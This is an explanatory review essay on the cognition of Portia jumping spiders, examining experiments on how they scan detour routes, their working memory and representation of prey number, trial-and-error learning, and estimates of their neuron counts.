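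In the second experiment, 35 spiders looked at a cricket while a cross, another cricket, a shrinking disc or a growing disc appeared. The growing disc, which looks like something coming closer, was the most likely to draw their gaze away. Once Bruce and colleagues allowed for the order of the trials, its advantage over the cross was no longer statistically significant, but its advantage over the second cricket and the shrinking disc remained significant.

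Bruce and colleagues compare this with human vision, in which the sharp centre and the blurred surroundings also compete for control of the eyes. People doing a demanding task in the centre of their view are worse at noticing things at the edge. Absorbed spiders seem to have a similar problem. In unpublished pilot tests, *Freya pachomius* jumping spiders watching a video of a cricket were easier to catch with a vial than those facing a blank screen.

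Some recognition takes place before the principal eyes are involved. In experiments with patterns of moving dots, jumping spiders used their secondary eyes to tell a pattern that moved like the joints of a walking animal from a random one. *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* (2024) tested each pair of eyes separately and found that only spiders with uncovered anterior lateral eyes could tell the patterns apart. These spiders turned towards the walking pattern, whereas spiders in earlier work had turned towards the random one, so the ability to tell the patterns apart looks more dependable than the preference for one of them.

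*Portia*'s supposed habit of doing one thing at a time therefore applies to only part of what a jumping spider's eyes do. While the principal eyes examine one object, the secondary eyes monitor everything else. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes the secondary eyes' work as preattentive, meaning that it happens before the spider attends to anything in particular. Hill's anatomical drawings show a separate first processing centre in the brain for each eye, which allows parallel processing. Like humans, the spider processes detail serially and rough vision in parallel.

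### Recordings from single neurons

Eye-trackers follow a jumping spider's retinas, but studying how its brain responds to what it sees requires an electrode in the brain. For half a century nobody managed to record this way. Spiders extend their legs by hydraulic pressure, so their body fluid is pressurized, and they did not tolerate the usual operations. *Researchers record sight neurons in jumping spider brain* (2014) describes how Gil Menda, Ron Hoy and their colleagues at Cornell University solved the problem in *Phidippus audax* by making a hole so small that it sealed itself around a hair-thin tungsten electrode.

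The team held the spider in a 3D-printed harness and covered some of its eyes with blinders. When the image of a fly moved across a screen, individual neurons fired in bursts. The visual areas responded very little to the image when only one set of eyes was uncovered, but they became active when different sets were uncovered together. Team member Paul Shamble concluded that the brain "needs all the eyes open" to process information.

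That claim is too broad, because the spiders in Jakob's eye-tracker kept scanning still objects when their anterior lateral eyes were covered. Both results can be right, since the Cornell team showed its spiders a moving fly and recorded from only a few places in the brain. The team established that some neurons combine signals from different eyes, and that the combined response is greater than the sum of the responses to each signal alone. They did not record from *Portia*, and their spiders had no route to choose. Nobody can yet tell from this method whether a neuron that helps assess one route also helps assess the next.

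### How the gaze settles on a route

By 1997, Tarsitano and Jackson had searched their data for a simple rule that would predict which rod *Portia* chose, but found none. They suggested studying how the spider scans instead. Michael Tarsitano then did this with Richard Andrew at the University of Sussex, using *Portia labiata* and routes that sometimes had a gap.

Tarsitano and Andrew used three layouts. In one, both routes led to the lure, which showed how the spiders behave when either route will do. In the other two, a gap made one route impassable. At first the spiders looked at both routes, but by the end of the inspection they were looking almost entirely at the complete one, which they then chose. When they left, the great majority headed for the route they had looked at most.

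Tarsitano and Andrew found that two rules could describe the scanning. While a spider was looking along a horizontal part of a route, away from the lure, it kept turning in the same direction. When it reached the end of that part, it turned back towards the lure.

Suppose the spider starts at the lure and follows a horizontal rod outwards with its eyes. If the rod is whole, the spider's gaze continues towards the start of the route. If the rod has a gap, the spider's gaze returns to the lure from there, so each time it spends a little less time on the broken route than it would on a whole one, and it never follows that route to its beginning. Over many turns, the two rules bring the spider's gaze onto the complete route without the spider ever judging that one route is better.

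These recordings are the best evidence for the line-following explanation of *Portia*'s detours, and they add some detail to it. They also make the detours look less impressive than popular accounts do. The spider would need only a running total of where it had been looking, not a map of the scene, and could then walk towards the place with the highest total.

The spiders' looking may have reflected their decision instead of producing it. People who are choosing between two things tend to look longer at the one they are about to pick, and the spiders might likewise have looked at the complete route towards the end because they had already chosen it. Tarsitano and Andrew described the scanning well but could not rule this out. To do that, an experimenter would have to change where the spider looks, for instance by making one part of a broken route jiggle, and see whether its choice changes.

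Watching a spider's body pivot also doesn't show exactly where it is looking, because its retinas can swing up to 35 degrees inside its head. The spider may be facing one rod while examining another. An eye-tracker would show which rod it was examining, but a spider in an eye-tracker cannot walk anywhere. A poster abstract from the 2016 conference at which Gilbert and Perkins presented *Spatial cognition in jumping spiders* describes another method. The researchers filmed the retinas of freely walking spiders through their transparent bodies, including some spiders that were inspecting a scaffold for a way off. One retina followed a target more closely than the other, and when it reached the end of its range, the body might turn. This suggests that spiders turn their bodies to look beyond the range of their retinas, and that counting body turns misses much of their looking.

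Tarsitano's 2006 study examined the part of the detour when the spider is already walking. Nineteen spiders went to the side they had last faced and 7 went to the other, a split that would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred. The last direction of gaze therefore predicts the choice. For the 7 exceptions, at least, the route was still open to revision after the scan, so *Portia* may do some of its choosing while walking.

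### How long they look

Most popular accounts give a figure for how long *Portia* thinks. Peter Watts wrote that it can take up to two hours. According to a Comic Vine fan page, *Portia labiata* may take up to an hour to plan its tactics before moving. The published experiments contain fewer measurements than these claims suggest, and researchers timed different things.

| Spiders | What the researchers timed | Time |
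|---|---|---|
| Salticids in Land's ophthalmoscope | One slow rotation of the retinas | 5 to 15 seconds |
| *Trite planiceps*, four-route test | Longest inspection | 16 minutes |
| *Marpissa marina*, four-route test | Longest inspection | 32 minutes |
| Salticids in Cross and Jackson's water experiments | Time on the tower, for a trial to count | 10 minutes to 1 hour |

Tarsitano and Jackson's 1997 paper gives no scanning times at all.

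Cross and Jackson set a limit of one hour in the water experiments, so none of the trials they counted could have shown a longer wait. In more than 80% of trials in their later experiment, the spider left the tower between ten minutes and an hour after reaching it. An hour is therefore near the top of the normal range for that apparatus, and two hours is longer than any wait they counted. Nelson's figure of several hours, for spiders escaping across water, covers the whole task and not just the looking.

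A spider's time on the tower may also include time not spent on the problem. It could meet Cross and Jackson's four-minute minimum for looking and still spend most of an hour resting, watching for danger, or looking at parts of the laboratory unrelated to its route.

### What the slowness shows

At least three explanations other than a shortage of neurons could account for the many minutes that a *Portia* spends on a tower.

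The narrow field of view is the most obvious explanation for the long looking time, because it forces the spider to look piece by piece. By Land's timings, the retinas could make between 16 and 48 full rotations in four minutes. A scene with two boxes and two winding walkways has perhaps one or two dozen parts worth examining. If the spider gave each part one or two rotations, the looking alone could fill the four minutes, leaving no time to be explained by slow thought. This is only a rough estimate, since Land worked with other salticids and simple shapes, and *Portia* may not rotate its retinas for every rod.

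Humans also look piece by piece, but they move their eyes about three times a second. A person could look at all the parts of that scene in well under a minute, so the narrow field of view does not explain why each look takes the spider so much longer.

The spider could be slow because it has few neurons, or because of the eye itself. Its strip-shaped retina has to sweep across an object that a round fovea takes in at once. Narrow receptors in a tiny eye also catch little light, and a receptor can make up for that by collecting light for longer. Both would slow the spider down even if it had far more neurons.

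A small brain might also make a spider look for longer for a reason that Watts did not describe. In the doctoral thesis *Brain miniaturization and its implications for cognition*, De Agrò argues that cognitive processes need only a handful of well-organised cells, and that extra neurons mainly provide a larger memory and more resistance to noise. If that is right, a spider would run much the same process as a larger brain, rather than emulate that brain piece by piece, but with a smaller memory and noisier signals. It might have to look at the same rod again because it had forgotten the first view or could not trust it. This would still trade time for neurons, though more modestly, and it predicts that a spider should look back more often as the scene gets larger.

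Camouflage is a second rival explanation. It explains the slow stalking better than the scanning, because a spider trying to stay unnoticed would do best to keep its body still and move only its retinas, whereas a scanning *Portia* pivots from object to object. Camouflage may make it safer for *Portia* to be slow. The *Freya* spiders were easy to catch while they watched a cricket, which suggests that a long, absorbed look is dangerous for a salticid, and an animal that resembles a scrap of dead leaf runs less risk while it looks.

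The third reason for a pause is dangerous prey. The spider in McCrone's article was facing a *Scytodes*, so its pause can be explained without appealing to neurons. *Interpopulation variation in the risk-related decisions of Portia labiata* (Jackson, Pollard and colleagues, 2002) compared spiders from two places in the Philippines. At Los Baños, where the spitting spider *Scytodes pallidus* lives, *Portia labiata* adjusts its approach to how dangerous the spitting spider is. *Portia labiata* from Sagada, where the spitting spider is absent, does not make comparable adjustments. The two populations presumably have brains of about the same size, so the difference must come from each population's history with this prey. The study concerned tactics, not the length of pauses, but it shows that natural selection can make one population of *Portia* more careful than another without changing brain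 size.

Caution does not fully explain why *Portia* moves slowly, because it also takes its time with harmless lures. But a spider cannot know that a lure is harmless until it reaches it, and an animal that evolved to hunt other spiders may be careful by habit.

### The experiment that would tell them apart

The first question is whether the time helps the spider. Nelson's link between longer surveys and safer choices cannot answer it, because the spiders themselves decided how long to look. An experimenter could instead hide the scene after two, five or twenty minutes, chosen at random. If accuracy rose with the time allowed, the time would be useful. If two minutes were enough, most of the wait would have some other purpose.

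Even if extra time helps the spider, it could be spending that time looking rather than computing. An experiment could separate the two by making the problem harder while keeping the amount to look at constant. One scene might join a set of rods into a simple route, and another might join the same rods, at the same size and distance, so that the spider must follow more connections to link the prey to the start. A camera on the retinas would record how long the spider looked at each rod. If looking limits the spider's speed, it should take about the same time with both scenes. If computing does, it should spend longer on the harder scene, or stay in place after it has looked at everything. Repeating both scenes with prey facing toward and away from the spider, and with a harmless spider and a *Scytodes*, would show how much of the delay comes from stealth and caution.

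Even a positive result would not show that *Portia* reuses its neurons. That would still require recording from cells while the spider looks from one route to the other, to see whether the same cells respond to both in turn.

Nobody appears to have published either experiment with *Portia*, though the component methods exist. Researchers have filmed the retinas of transparent walking spiders as they searched for an escape route, and *Research shows spider eyes work together to track stimuli* (2018) mentions a group at Cornell that records from a spider's brain while it views pictures in the eye-tracker. Bee researchers have gone further with the behavioural half by filming how bees inspect patterns part by part. For *Portia*, the closest scanning data are still those of Tarsitano and Andrew, who did not vary the difficulty of the problem independently of how much there was to see.

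## Experiments on memory, number and trial and error

If *Portia* saves neurons by working in sequence, its memory limits what it can do that way, because it has to remember the result of each step until a later step uses it. The detour experiments show that the spider remembers something after its prey goes out of sight, but they don't show how much it remembers or for how long.

Human working memory usually lasts seconds or minutes, according to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, though a plan or an intention may last longer. Human working memory can be unconscious, so finding working memory in a spider does not show that the spider has experiences.

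### Prey behind a shutter

Researchers can test what an animal remembers by changing something while it cannot see and watching for a reaction. They often do this with infants too young to talk. The infant sees an object disappear behind a screen, and the experimenter sometimes swaps the object before removing the screen. Infants who look longer at the changed scene must have kept some representation of the old one. This change in behaviour is called expectancy violation.

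Cross and Jackson (2013), in *Specialised use of working memory by Portia africana, a spider-eating salticid*, adapted the method to hunting by recording whether the spider attacked rather than how long it looked. A hungry adult female walked up a narrow ramp towards a lure that twitched every 15 seconds, and stopped at the top, 5 cm away. Once she had faced the lure for 30 seconds, the experimenters hid it behind a shutter for 90 seconds. Meanwhile, they took the lure off its pin and put back either the same one or a different one. Then they raised the shutter and gave her five minutes to leap.

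Each group contained 35 or 50 laboratory-reared spiders that had never met the kinds of prey in the experiment. Each spider had one trial, and the experimenters discarded at most 10% of the trials in any group. A leap is much easier to score than a direction of gaze.

Significantly fewer spiders leapt when the prey had changed. This held for swaps between two species of *Argyrodes*, small spiders that steal food from other spiders' webs, between two web-builders, *Pycnacantha* and *Arachnura*, and between yellow and brown *Arachnura*. Turning the same prey by 90 or 180 degrees made no significant difference in seven of the eight comparisons. The other reached p = 0.040, but chance alone would produce at least one result that low in eight comparisons about a quarter of the time.

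The paper gives the attack rates as a bar chart, but its test statistics and group sizes set rough limits on the effects. When a *Pycnacantha* replaced a brown *Arachnura*, the share of spiders that leapt was at least 48 percentage points lower than in the control group. For the colour changes, the drop was at most about 36 points. In the case with the larger drop, the spiders may have noticed the change in size more than the change in species, since the *Pycnacantha* were 5 mm long and the *Arachnura* 8 mm. Cross and Jackson also could not rule out that the spiders told the two colour forms apart by brightness and not by colour.

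It is odd that a hungry predator should refuse suitable prey because it expected another kind. A preference for certain prey does not explain this, because spiders in the control groups attacked all the kinds at similar rates. Cross and Jackson suggest that the spiders felt exposed on the open ramp, and that surprised ones left rather than risk staying to work out what they now faced. The spiders that leapt at a changed lure were no slower than the controls. Cross and Jackson predict that spiders with somewhere to hide would stay and hesitate. Testing this would show whether checking a mismatch takes extra time.

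Priming could produce the same result without any comparison of old and new prey. The smell of a familiar kind of prey makes some jumping spiders more attentive to its appearance, even if they have never seen it. Looking at one kind of prey for thirty seconds might likewise make a spider quicker to recognise that kind and worse at recognising others. Priming would still require memory, since its effect has to last through the 90 seconds, but less than comparing a remembered picture of the first prey with the second.

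The memory does not seem to be a picture, because a picture would no longer match once the prey had turned. Cross and Jackson propose that the spider inherits a representation of each common kind of prey, and that a brief look brings the right one into working memory. If so, the spider only has to store which member of a list it saw, which takes little memory and would help an animal with few neurons. But all the prey in the experiment live in the same habitat as *P. africana*, so the results cannot distinguish an inherited list from quick learning. A better test would use prey from another continent. If the spiders also reacted to swaps between kinds their ancestors never met, they could not be relying on an inherited list alone.

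### One, two and many

Keeping track of several prey animals takes more memory than keeping track of one. Cross and Jackson (2017), in *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*, tested how many prey *P. africana* can represent, this time with juveniles only 5 mm long. The number of prey matters to *Portia* because it often faces more than one prey spider at once, as the two biologists explained in the Royal Society's *Can spiders really count* (2017).

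The juvenile saw between one and six lures from the top of a tower. To reach them, it had to walk directly away from them, take a walkway, and climb a second tower with opaque walls. While it was at the bottom of that tower, the experimenters replaced the lures with either the same number or a different number. At the top, it saw the lures again and could either cross a ramp to them or leave by another path. The experimenters compared how many spiders crossed when the number had changed and when it had not.

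| Change in number | Smaller number as a share of the larger | Fewer spiders crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 25% | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 33% | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 33% | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 and 6 | 50% | No |
| 2 and 3 | 67% | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 75% | No |

It made no difference whether the larger number came first or second, so the spiders were not simply drawn to more prey or put off by it. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey while keeping the number the same had no detectable effect either.

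*Portia* reacted to the difference between 2 and 3 prey but not to the difference between 3 and 6. This is good evidence that the spider registers prey as separate individuals and treats three or more as a single category, "many". Many other animals compare quantities by ratio, so that telling 10 from 20 is about as easy as telling 20 from 40. If *Portia* did this, it should have found 3 and 6 easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, and as easy as 2 and 4. Cross and colleagues compare the spider's performance with that of infants about a year old, but say that it is not abstract arithmetic.

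The spiders need not be counting, either. They could recognise a single animal, a pair and a crowd as three kinds of scene, much as they recognise kinds of prey. The controls for arrangement make this less likely, but failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, particularly in a test that also failed to detect a change from three prey to six.

### Slow registration

People can recognise two or three objects at a glance, an ability called subitizing. Cross and colleagues rejected the idea that *Portia* does the same, because the spider is far too slow. Primates in comparable experiments normally respond within a few seconds of seeing the objects, whereas *Portia* normally inspects them methodically and takes a minute or longer. Cross and colleagues propose that the spider registers the prey one at a time, stores a separate representation of each, and compares these with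 the prey it sees on the second tower, up to 21 minutes after leaving the first.

This is the closest the *Portia* researchers' own experiments come to the hypothesis that thinking time can stand in for neurons. A primate and a spider arrive at the same small numbers, but the primate seems to register the objects together, while the spider takes them one at a time and needs many times longer.

But the evidence that the spider takes prey one at a time is indirect. Cross and colleagues infer it from the spider's overall slowness, which could have other causes. At the speeds Land measured, the retinas can make only one to four rotations per animal in a minute spent on a group of three, so the spider could be spending most of that minute looking. If it does register prey singly, its inspection time should increase with each animal up to three and then level off, because it does not distinguish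 three from six. An eye-tracker could test this, and would also show whether the spider looks at every animal in a group of six or stops at the third.

Even if the prediction held, the narrow retina could be the reason for the sequence.

The spiders may also have had to remember the prey for less than 21 minutes. Cross and colleagues write in one place that the prey went out of view as the spider climbed the second tower, and in another that the spider could not see it at any point during the detour. If the prey was still visible from the walkway, the spider could have refreshed its memory on the way. The spiders walked at their own pace, and 21 minutes is the longest interval in the trials, not a measured limit on their memory. Finding that limit would mean delaying spiders until they stopped reacting to a change.

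At face value, the interval is long for working memory, though not for an intention. The spider might instead store what it saw in a more lasting form and retrieve it at the top of the second tower, which would produce the same behaviour.

The limit on number is a bigger problem for the idea that *Portia* assembles a plan from fragments. If the spider can hold only about three things in memory at once, it cannot build up the whole scene there and then work on it. But it may not have to, because the scene stays in view while it stands on the tower. A spider that forgets where a rod leads can look again. If it chooses by following a line with its eyes, it needs to remember only where its gaze has reached and perhaps where the prey is.

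It is unknown whether the limit of three applies to parts of a route as well as to prey. In 2017, Cross and Jackson told the Royal Society that they next wanted to test whether *Portia* can track the number of prey and the number of rivals at the same time. If it could track both as well as it tracks either alone, the limit would apply to each kind of object separately, and the spider's total memory would be larger than the experiment on prey suggests.

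### Trial and error in the web

*Portia* solves some problems with hardly any memory, by trying one thing after another. For example, it can make a seemingly unlimited number of different signals on another spider's web, because it can move each of its eight legs and two palps independently. It tries different signals and keeps using one only if the resident spider responds as *Portia* wants. Jackson and his colleagues call this a generate-and-test algorithm.

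This is a search, like the search through twelve rooms, but *Portia* carries it out by trying signals on the resident spider. *Portia* does not need to predict how the resident will react to a given pattern of plucks, which might be very hard, because it can observe the reaction. It only has to remember its last signal and notice whether it worked. This lets *Portia* hunt a wide range of spiders without an inherited tactic for each, which may partly solve the storage puzzle that Jackson's laboratory had described in computing terms.

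To see whether trial and error works outside the web, Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano (2001), in *Trial-and-error solving of a confinement problem by a jumping spider, Portia fimbriata*, put spiders on an island in a tray of water, surrounded by an atoll. A spider could leave by swimming the whole way or by leaping about halfway and swimming the rest. The experimenters chose at random beforehand which method would succeed. If the spider used that method, they used a small plastic scoop to make waves that carried it to the atoll. If it used the other, they made waves that pushed it back to the island.

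Spiders that had reached the atoll usually used the same method again to reach the edge of the tray, and those that had been pushed back usually switched. *Portia* is not known to cross water routinely in nature and does not encounter plastic scoops there, so the spiders had probably not inherited the solution. But they needed only a very simple rule, which was to repeat a method that worked and change one that failed. Because there were only two methods, a spider that switched after a failure was certain to choose the right one.

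Flexible behaviour like this is therefore weak evidence of complex processing. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity* recommends that researchers base their starting assumption on what they know of an animal's ecology. It finds good reason to expect complex abilities in *Portia*, its worked example, because the spider hunts varied and dangerous prey. That expectation is reasonable, but the island experiment cannot confirm it, since a spider could behave this way by remembering only one choice and its outcome.

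Cross and colleagues describe a later experiment with nine species from *Portia*'s subfamily. Seven of them, including two species of *Portia*, deceive other spiders with web signals that they work out by trial and error. In the experiment, all seven tended to repeat successful choices and abandon unsuccessful ones. The other two, *Cocalus gibbosus* and *Paracyrba wanlessi*, are not known to hunt by deceit, and there was no evidence that they solved the problem. Cross and colleagues infer that natural selection for flexible signalling made the deceivers good at trial and error in general.

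Two species are a small sample for that inference, and their failure may not reflect a lack of ability. Cross and colleagues discuss the psychologist Euan Macphail, who argued that when one species fails a test that another passes, the cause may be a difference in motivation or senses rather than intelligence. A *Cocalus* that is less troubled by being on an island, or less sensitive to being pushed by waves, would also fail.

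A comparison within one species avoids some of these difficulties. In *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem*, Jackson, Cross and Carter (2006) tested *Portia labiata* from Los Baños and Sagada, the two Philippine populations that differ in how they approach dangerous prey. (Cross and colleagues now assign these spiders to *P. occidentalis*.) The Los Baños spiders rely more on trial and error when they signal, and they were also more inclined to use it to solve the island problem. Here too, brain size is unlikely to explain the difference.

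### Testing by acting and testing in advance

Trial and error is a poor method when a mistake is fatal or the spider gets only one attempt. A *Portia* that tested routes by walking them might lose its prey or meet a *Scytodes* head-on. In the detour experiments, *Portia* chose correctly without trying either route, so any testing it did happened before it moved.

Cross and colleagues contrast this with experiments on octopuses, turtles, dogs and cats, which typically see food behind glass or a wire fence. These much larger animals usually try repeatedly to reach the food directly before they go around the barrier. *Portia* made no repeated attempts in the water experiments. Cross and colleagues do not conclude that the spider is cleverer than a dog, and the comparison would not support that conclusion. Food behind a see-through barrier mainly tests whether an animal can resist going straight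 for it, whereas *Portia* had two boxes that were plainly out of reach. When the direct way looked more feasible, as in the 2019 experiment without a causeway, many spiders did head straight for the prey.

The two kinds of testing save neurons in different ways. On the web, the resident spider's nervous system judges every signal *Portia* makes, while *Portia* spends time and risks danger. Some of the hours that *Portia* spends hunting are therefore spent acting and waiting for a response rather than thinking slowly. On the tower, an aluminium rod does not react when the spider considers climbing it, so the spider has to do the judging itself. If it judges by following the rod with its eyes, it is still searching the world, but with its gaze instead of its legs.

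## How many neurons a jumping spider has

The time-for-neurons hypothesis assumes that *Portia* is short of neurons, and popular accounts usually give it 600,000. Wertheim (2007) gave this number without a source in the *Cabinet* article *Web Media* and called it roughly half the number in a fly or a honeybee. It can hardly be half of both, because a honeybee has about a million neurons and a fruit fly about 140,000. Wertheim quotes Simon Pollard and Duane Harland, who both worked with Robert Jackson, so the figure may have come from them. Upworthy's *Surprisingly smart jumping spiders can dream and recognize friends* gives a figure of about 100,000.

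Neither number comes from an actual count. Cross and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had ever literally counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. The figure of tens of thousands that Cross cites for larger spiders in *Comparative Cognition* comes from a 1984 study of a different spider.

### The spiders that anatomists have counted

That spider is *Cupiennius salei*, a large Central American species that hunts without a web. Two anatomists counted 50,900 cells in its brain and another 49,000 in the nerve centres below, so "tens of thousands" is right for the brain but too low for the whole central nervous system. A spider's central nervous system is a single mass with the gullet running through it. Artiushin, Corver and Gordus (2026), in *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider*, compare the part below the gullet, which mostly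 serves movement and touch, to an insect's nerve cord. The part above contains the centres that combine information, and only this part is a fair match for an insect's brain.

*Cupiennius* belongs to a different family from *Portia*, but anatomists rely on it because they know so little about other spiders. According to Artiushin and colleagues, most studies of the spider central nervous system have used this one species. At the other extreme of size is *Rayforstia*, a Tasmanian spider 0.9 mm long. In *Miniaturization does not change conserved spider anatomy*, Propistsova, Makarova and colleagues (2023) report that it has about 34,700 neurons, but their methods section does not explain how they arrived at the number.

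| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Rayforstia* | 34,700 | Central nervous system (19,800 in the brain) |
| *Cupiennius salei* | 100,000 | Central nervous system (50,900 in the brain) |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Brain |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | Brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Brain |
| Human | about 85 billion | Brain |

The fruit fly figure comes from a map of every neuron in one adult female's brain. The honeybee and mouse figures are the usual round numbers, and the human figure comes from Cross and colleagues.

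### How small a neuron can be

A small animal can fit in more neurons by making them smaller, but each cell body still has to hold a nucleus. In adult *Phidippus* jumping spiders, Hill lists neurons in the visual centres whose nuclei are 4 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across and fill most of the cell. Cell bodies in *Rayforstia* average 3.9 micrometres, and Propistsova and colleagues cite mites with cell bodies as small as 1.1 micrometres. Nerve fibres also have a size limit. They carry signals by opening channels in their membranes, and a channel sometimes opens by chance. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick fibre, but it can set off a false signal in a fibre much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre.

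Because of these limits, the nervous system takes up a larger share of the body in smaller spiders. It fills 31% of the front half of *Rayforstia*, compared with about 4% in large spiders. William Eberhard, who studies tiny orb weavers, said in Scientific American's *The Genius of Pinheads* that in some of them the brain extends into the legs and makes the underside of the body bulge.

Counting neurons also treats them all as equal, which may underestimate the spider's brain. Hill describes a typical spider neuron as sending out a single fibre, which may pass through several segments of the body and branch profusely. If separate branches can handle separate signals, one such cell might do work that would otherwise take several. But Cross and colleagues point out that a human neuron often has thousands or tens of thousands of connections, a number comparable to the total number of neurons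 in a spider's brain. Counting connections instead of cells would therefore widen the gap between spider and human brains.

Much of what a primate's brain does may depend on signals that circulate through huge populations of neurons, whereas a spider's brain may have to rely more on links between individual cells. A spider could still reuse neurons in the way the time-for-neurons hypothesis requires, because a loop through a few cells would be enough.

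### Spiderlings with tiny brains

A small brain does not necessarily have few neurons. According to earlier work cited by Hill, spiders form no new neurons in the central nervous system after leaving the egg sac. As a jumping spider grows, its nervous system only doubles in length, while the front half of its body becomes 4 to 10 times longer. Young and adult jumping spiders also have similar numbers of light receptors, packed more tightly in the young. The 5 mm juveniles that Cross and Jackson tested on numbers of prey may therefore have had about as many neurons as adults.

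In *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021) tested whether small size limits a spider's behaviour. They studied *Leucauge argyra*, an orb weaver. In a cramped space, an adult builds a web with fewer radii than usual and fewer, more closely spaced turns of sticky thread. The researchers put spiderlings in cylinders 9 to 24 mm wide and compared 17 features of their webs with earlier measurements from adults. The smallest spiderlings weighed about 0.1 mg, and an adult weighs about 80 mg.

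In 16 of the 17 features, the spiderlings' webs changed with the available space in much the same way as the adults' did. The spiderlings were as precise as adults in ten features, more precise in five and less precise in two. Some features follow from others, so the researchers estimated that the spiders make at least seven independent adjustments. Several comparisons had little statistical power and could have missed small differences, but if spiderlings were generally less precise, they would be unlikely to be more precise than adults in five features.

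Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues then estimated neuron numbers from published measurements of a related species, *Leucauge mariana*. In a spider's brain the cell bodies form an outer layer around a core of fibres. Dividing the volume of that layer by the volume of an average cell body gives a rough count:

- Spiderling: 4.35 million cubic micrometres ÷ 35.3 ≈ 123,000 neurons
- Adult: 88.3 million cubic micrometres ÷ 645 ≈ 137,000 neurons

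A spiderling's brain has about 4% of the volume of an adult's, but it seems to hold nearly as many neurons, because each neuron is much smaller. The brain also takes up about 48% of the front half of the spiderling's body, compared with 14% in an adult.

The totals are probably too high. The method assumes that neurons fill the layer completely, although gaps and supporting cells take up some of it. It also calculates cell volume from the average width, which underestimates the average volume when cells vary in size. If the rest of *Rayforstia*'s nervous system has the same proportion of fibres as its brain, the same arithmetic on its published measurements gives about 65,000 neurons, nearly twice the reported 34,700. Since the error should affect spiderlings and adults in much the same way, the similarity between their totals is more trustworthy than either total.

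If the estimates are roughly right, the study shows that smaller neurons can do the same job, but it doesn't show that fewer neurons can. The researchers did not consider how fast the spiders worked or how much they explored before building, so a spiderling that needed twice as long as an adult would have looked just as capable. Web building also depends little on learning, and small spiders may be worse at learning and memory. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues cite an experiment on the cellar spider *Pholcus phalangioides* in which small spiderlings apparently forgot lost prey sooner, judging by how long they searched after delays of up to 16 minutes. This fits De Agrò's view that extra neurons mainly provide a larger memory.

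The popular figure of 600,000 neurons would take up 0.04 cubic millimetres if every neuron were 5 micrometres wide, about the size of the smallest in *Phidippus*. That is less than half of the cell layer in an adult *Leucauge mariana*, so lack of space does not rule the figure out. Salticids also have particularly large visual centres, and a jumping spider could well have more neurons than *Cupiennius* despite its smaller body. But many of its neurons are much wider than 5 micrometres, and showing that 600,000 is possible is poor evidence that it is correct.

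### Other things a spider can spend

Besides taking more time, a spider could make up for a shortage of neurons by inheriting circuits for particular jobs. Cross and colleagues mention an argument that general problem-solving ability requires more brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain, so small animals should rely more on specialised abilities. Young jumping spiders can spin shelters and catch prey as soon as they emerge. Inheriting a circuit saves the neurons the animal would have needed to learn the behaviour, but each new specialism adds another circuit. One ability may sometimes serve several purposes, as trial and error seemed to in the island experiments.

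Dividing vision between different kinds of eye also saves cells. Wertheim gives the sharpest part of the principal eye's retina just 200 receptors. Covering the lens's whole 25-degree view as finely as the central 2 degrees would take roughly 150 times as many, or about 30,000. That is more than half the number of cells in the brain of *Cupiennius*, and the spider would also need neurons to process the extra signals. *Portia* avoids this by using its secondary eyes to aim one small sharp patch, but moving the patch around takes time.

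In *Extended spider cognition*, Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland argue that some of a spider's information processing happens outside its brain, in its body and its web. They start from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller must have at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, so a predator with varied prey has a lot to keep track of. A small animal also has to devote a larger share of its resources to its brain, so small predators with a broad diet have the most to gain from moving some of the work outside the brain. A web can do some of it by strengthening certain vibrations and weakening others before they reach the spider.

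Japyassú and Laland use a test called mutual manipulability to decide whether the web is part of the spider's cognitive system or only a tool. Under this test, two things belong to the same system if each can change the other's state. The spider changes the web by building and adjusting it, and the web changes what the spider senses, so they conclude that the threads and their arrangement are part of the system. Taken literally, the test is too broad. When *Portia* plucks a web and the resident spider reacts, each changes the other's state, but few people would call the prey part of *Portia*'s mind.

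Japyassú and Laland also point out that adult orb weavers vary 400,000-fold in body mass with no sign that the smallest perform worse, which they think may mean that tiny animals process information differently. The *Leucauge* estimates suggest a simpler explanation for spiderlings, which may have as many neurons as their mothers. The argument for different processing is stronger for the smallest species, if *Rayforstia* really has only a third as many neurons as *Cupiennius*.

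Cross replied that a spider needs a brain, not just silk, to notice an unexpected kind or number of prey. She is right about those experiments, because the spiders had no web to consult when the shutter rose or when they reached the second tower. Her reply is weaker against the broader idea that an animal can leave information in its surroundings and look it up when needed, as *Portia* can while standing on a tower.

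### What a count would change

*Portia* has far fewer neurons than a mammal on any of these figures, but the figures vary too much to calculate how long the spider should take to solve a problem. As a crude example, if a mouse solves a problem in one second using all 70 million of its neurons, and a spider does the same work in instalments, the spider would need about two minutes with 600,000 neurons but about 23 minutes with the 50,900 of *Cupiennius*. Watts's phrase "a few percent at a time" is too high even on his own figures, since 600,000 is less than 1% of 70 million.

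The calculation is also unrealistic, because no mouse uses its whole brain to choose a route. The comparison should use the number of neurons each animal has available for the task, but nobody knows that number for either animal. Computer models suggest that a few hundred neurons are enough to count objects. If choosing a route takes similarly few, both 600,000 and 50,900 would be enough.

Uncertainty about neuron counts matters most in comparisons among small animals. A shortage of neurons could explain why *Portia* is slower than other jumping spiders only if it had fewer neurons than they do, or did more with them. Counting the neurons in *Portia* and *Trite*, another jumping spider, would be a straightforward test of the first possibility. Artiushin and colleagues imaged the whole central nervous system of an orb weaver using a dye that marks the nucleus of every cell, and a count could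 start from similar images if anatomists could tell neurons from supporting cells. Without such a count, *Portia* may have more than half as many neurons as a honeybee or only about a twentieth as many.

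## Experiments and models of serial inspection in bees

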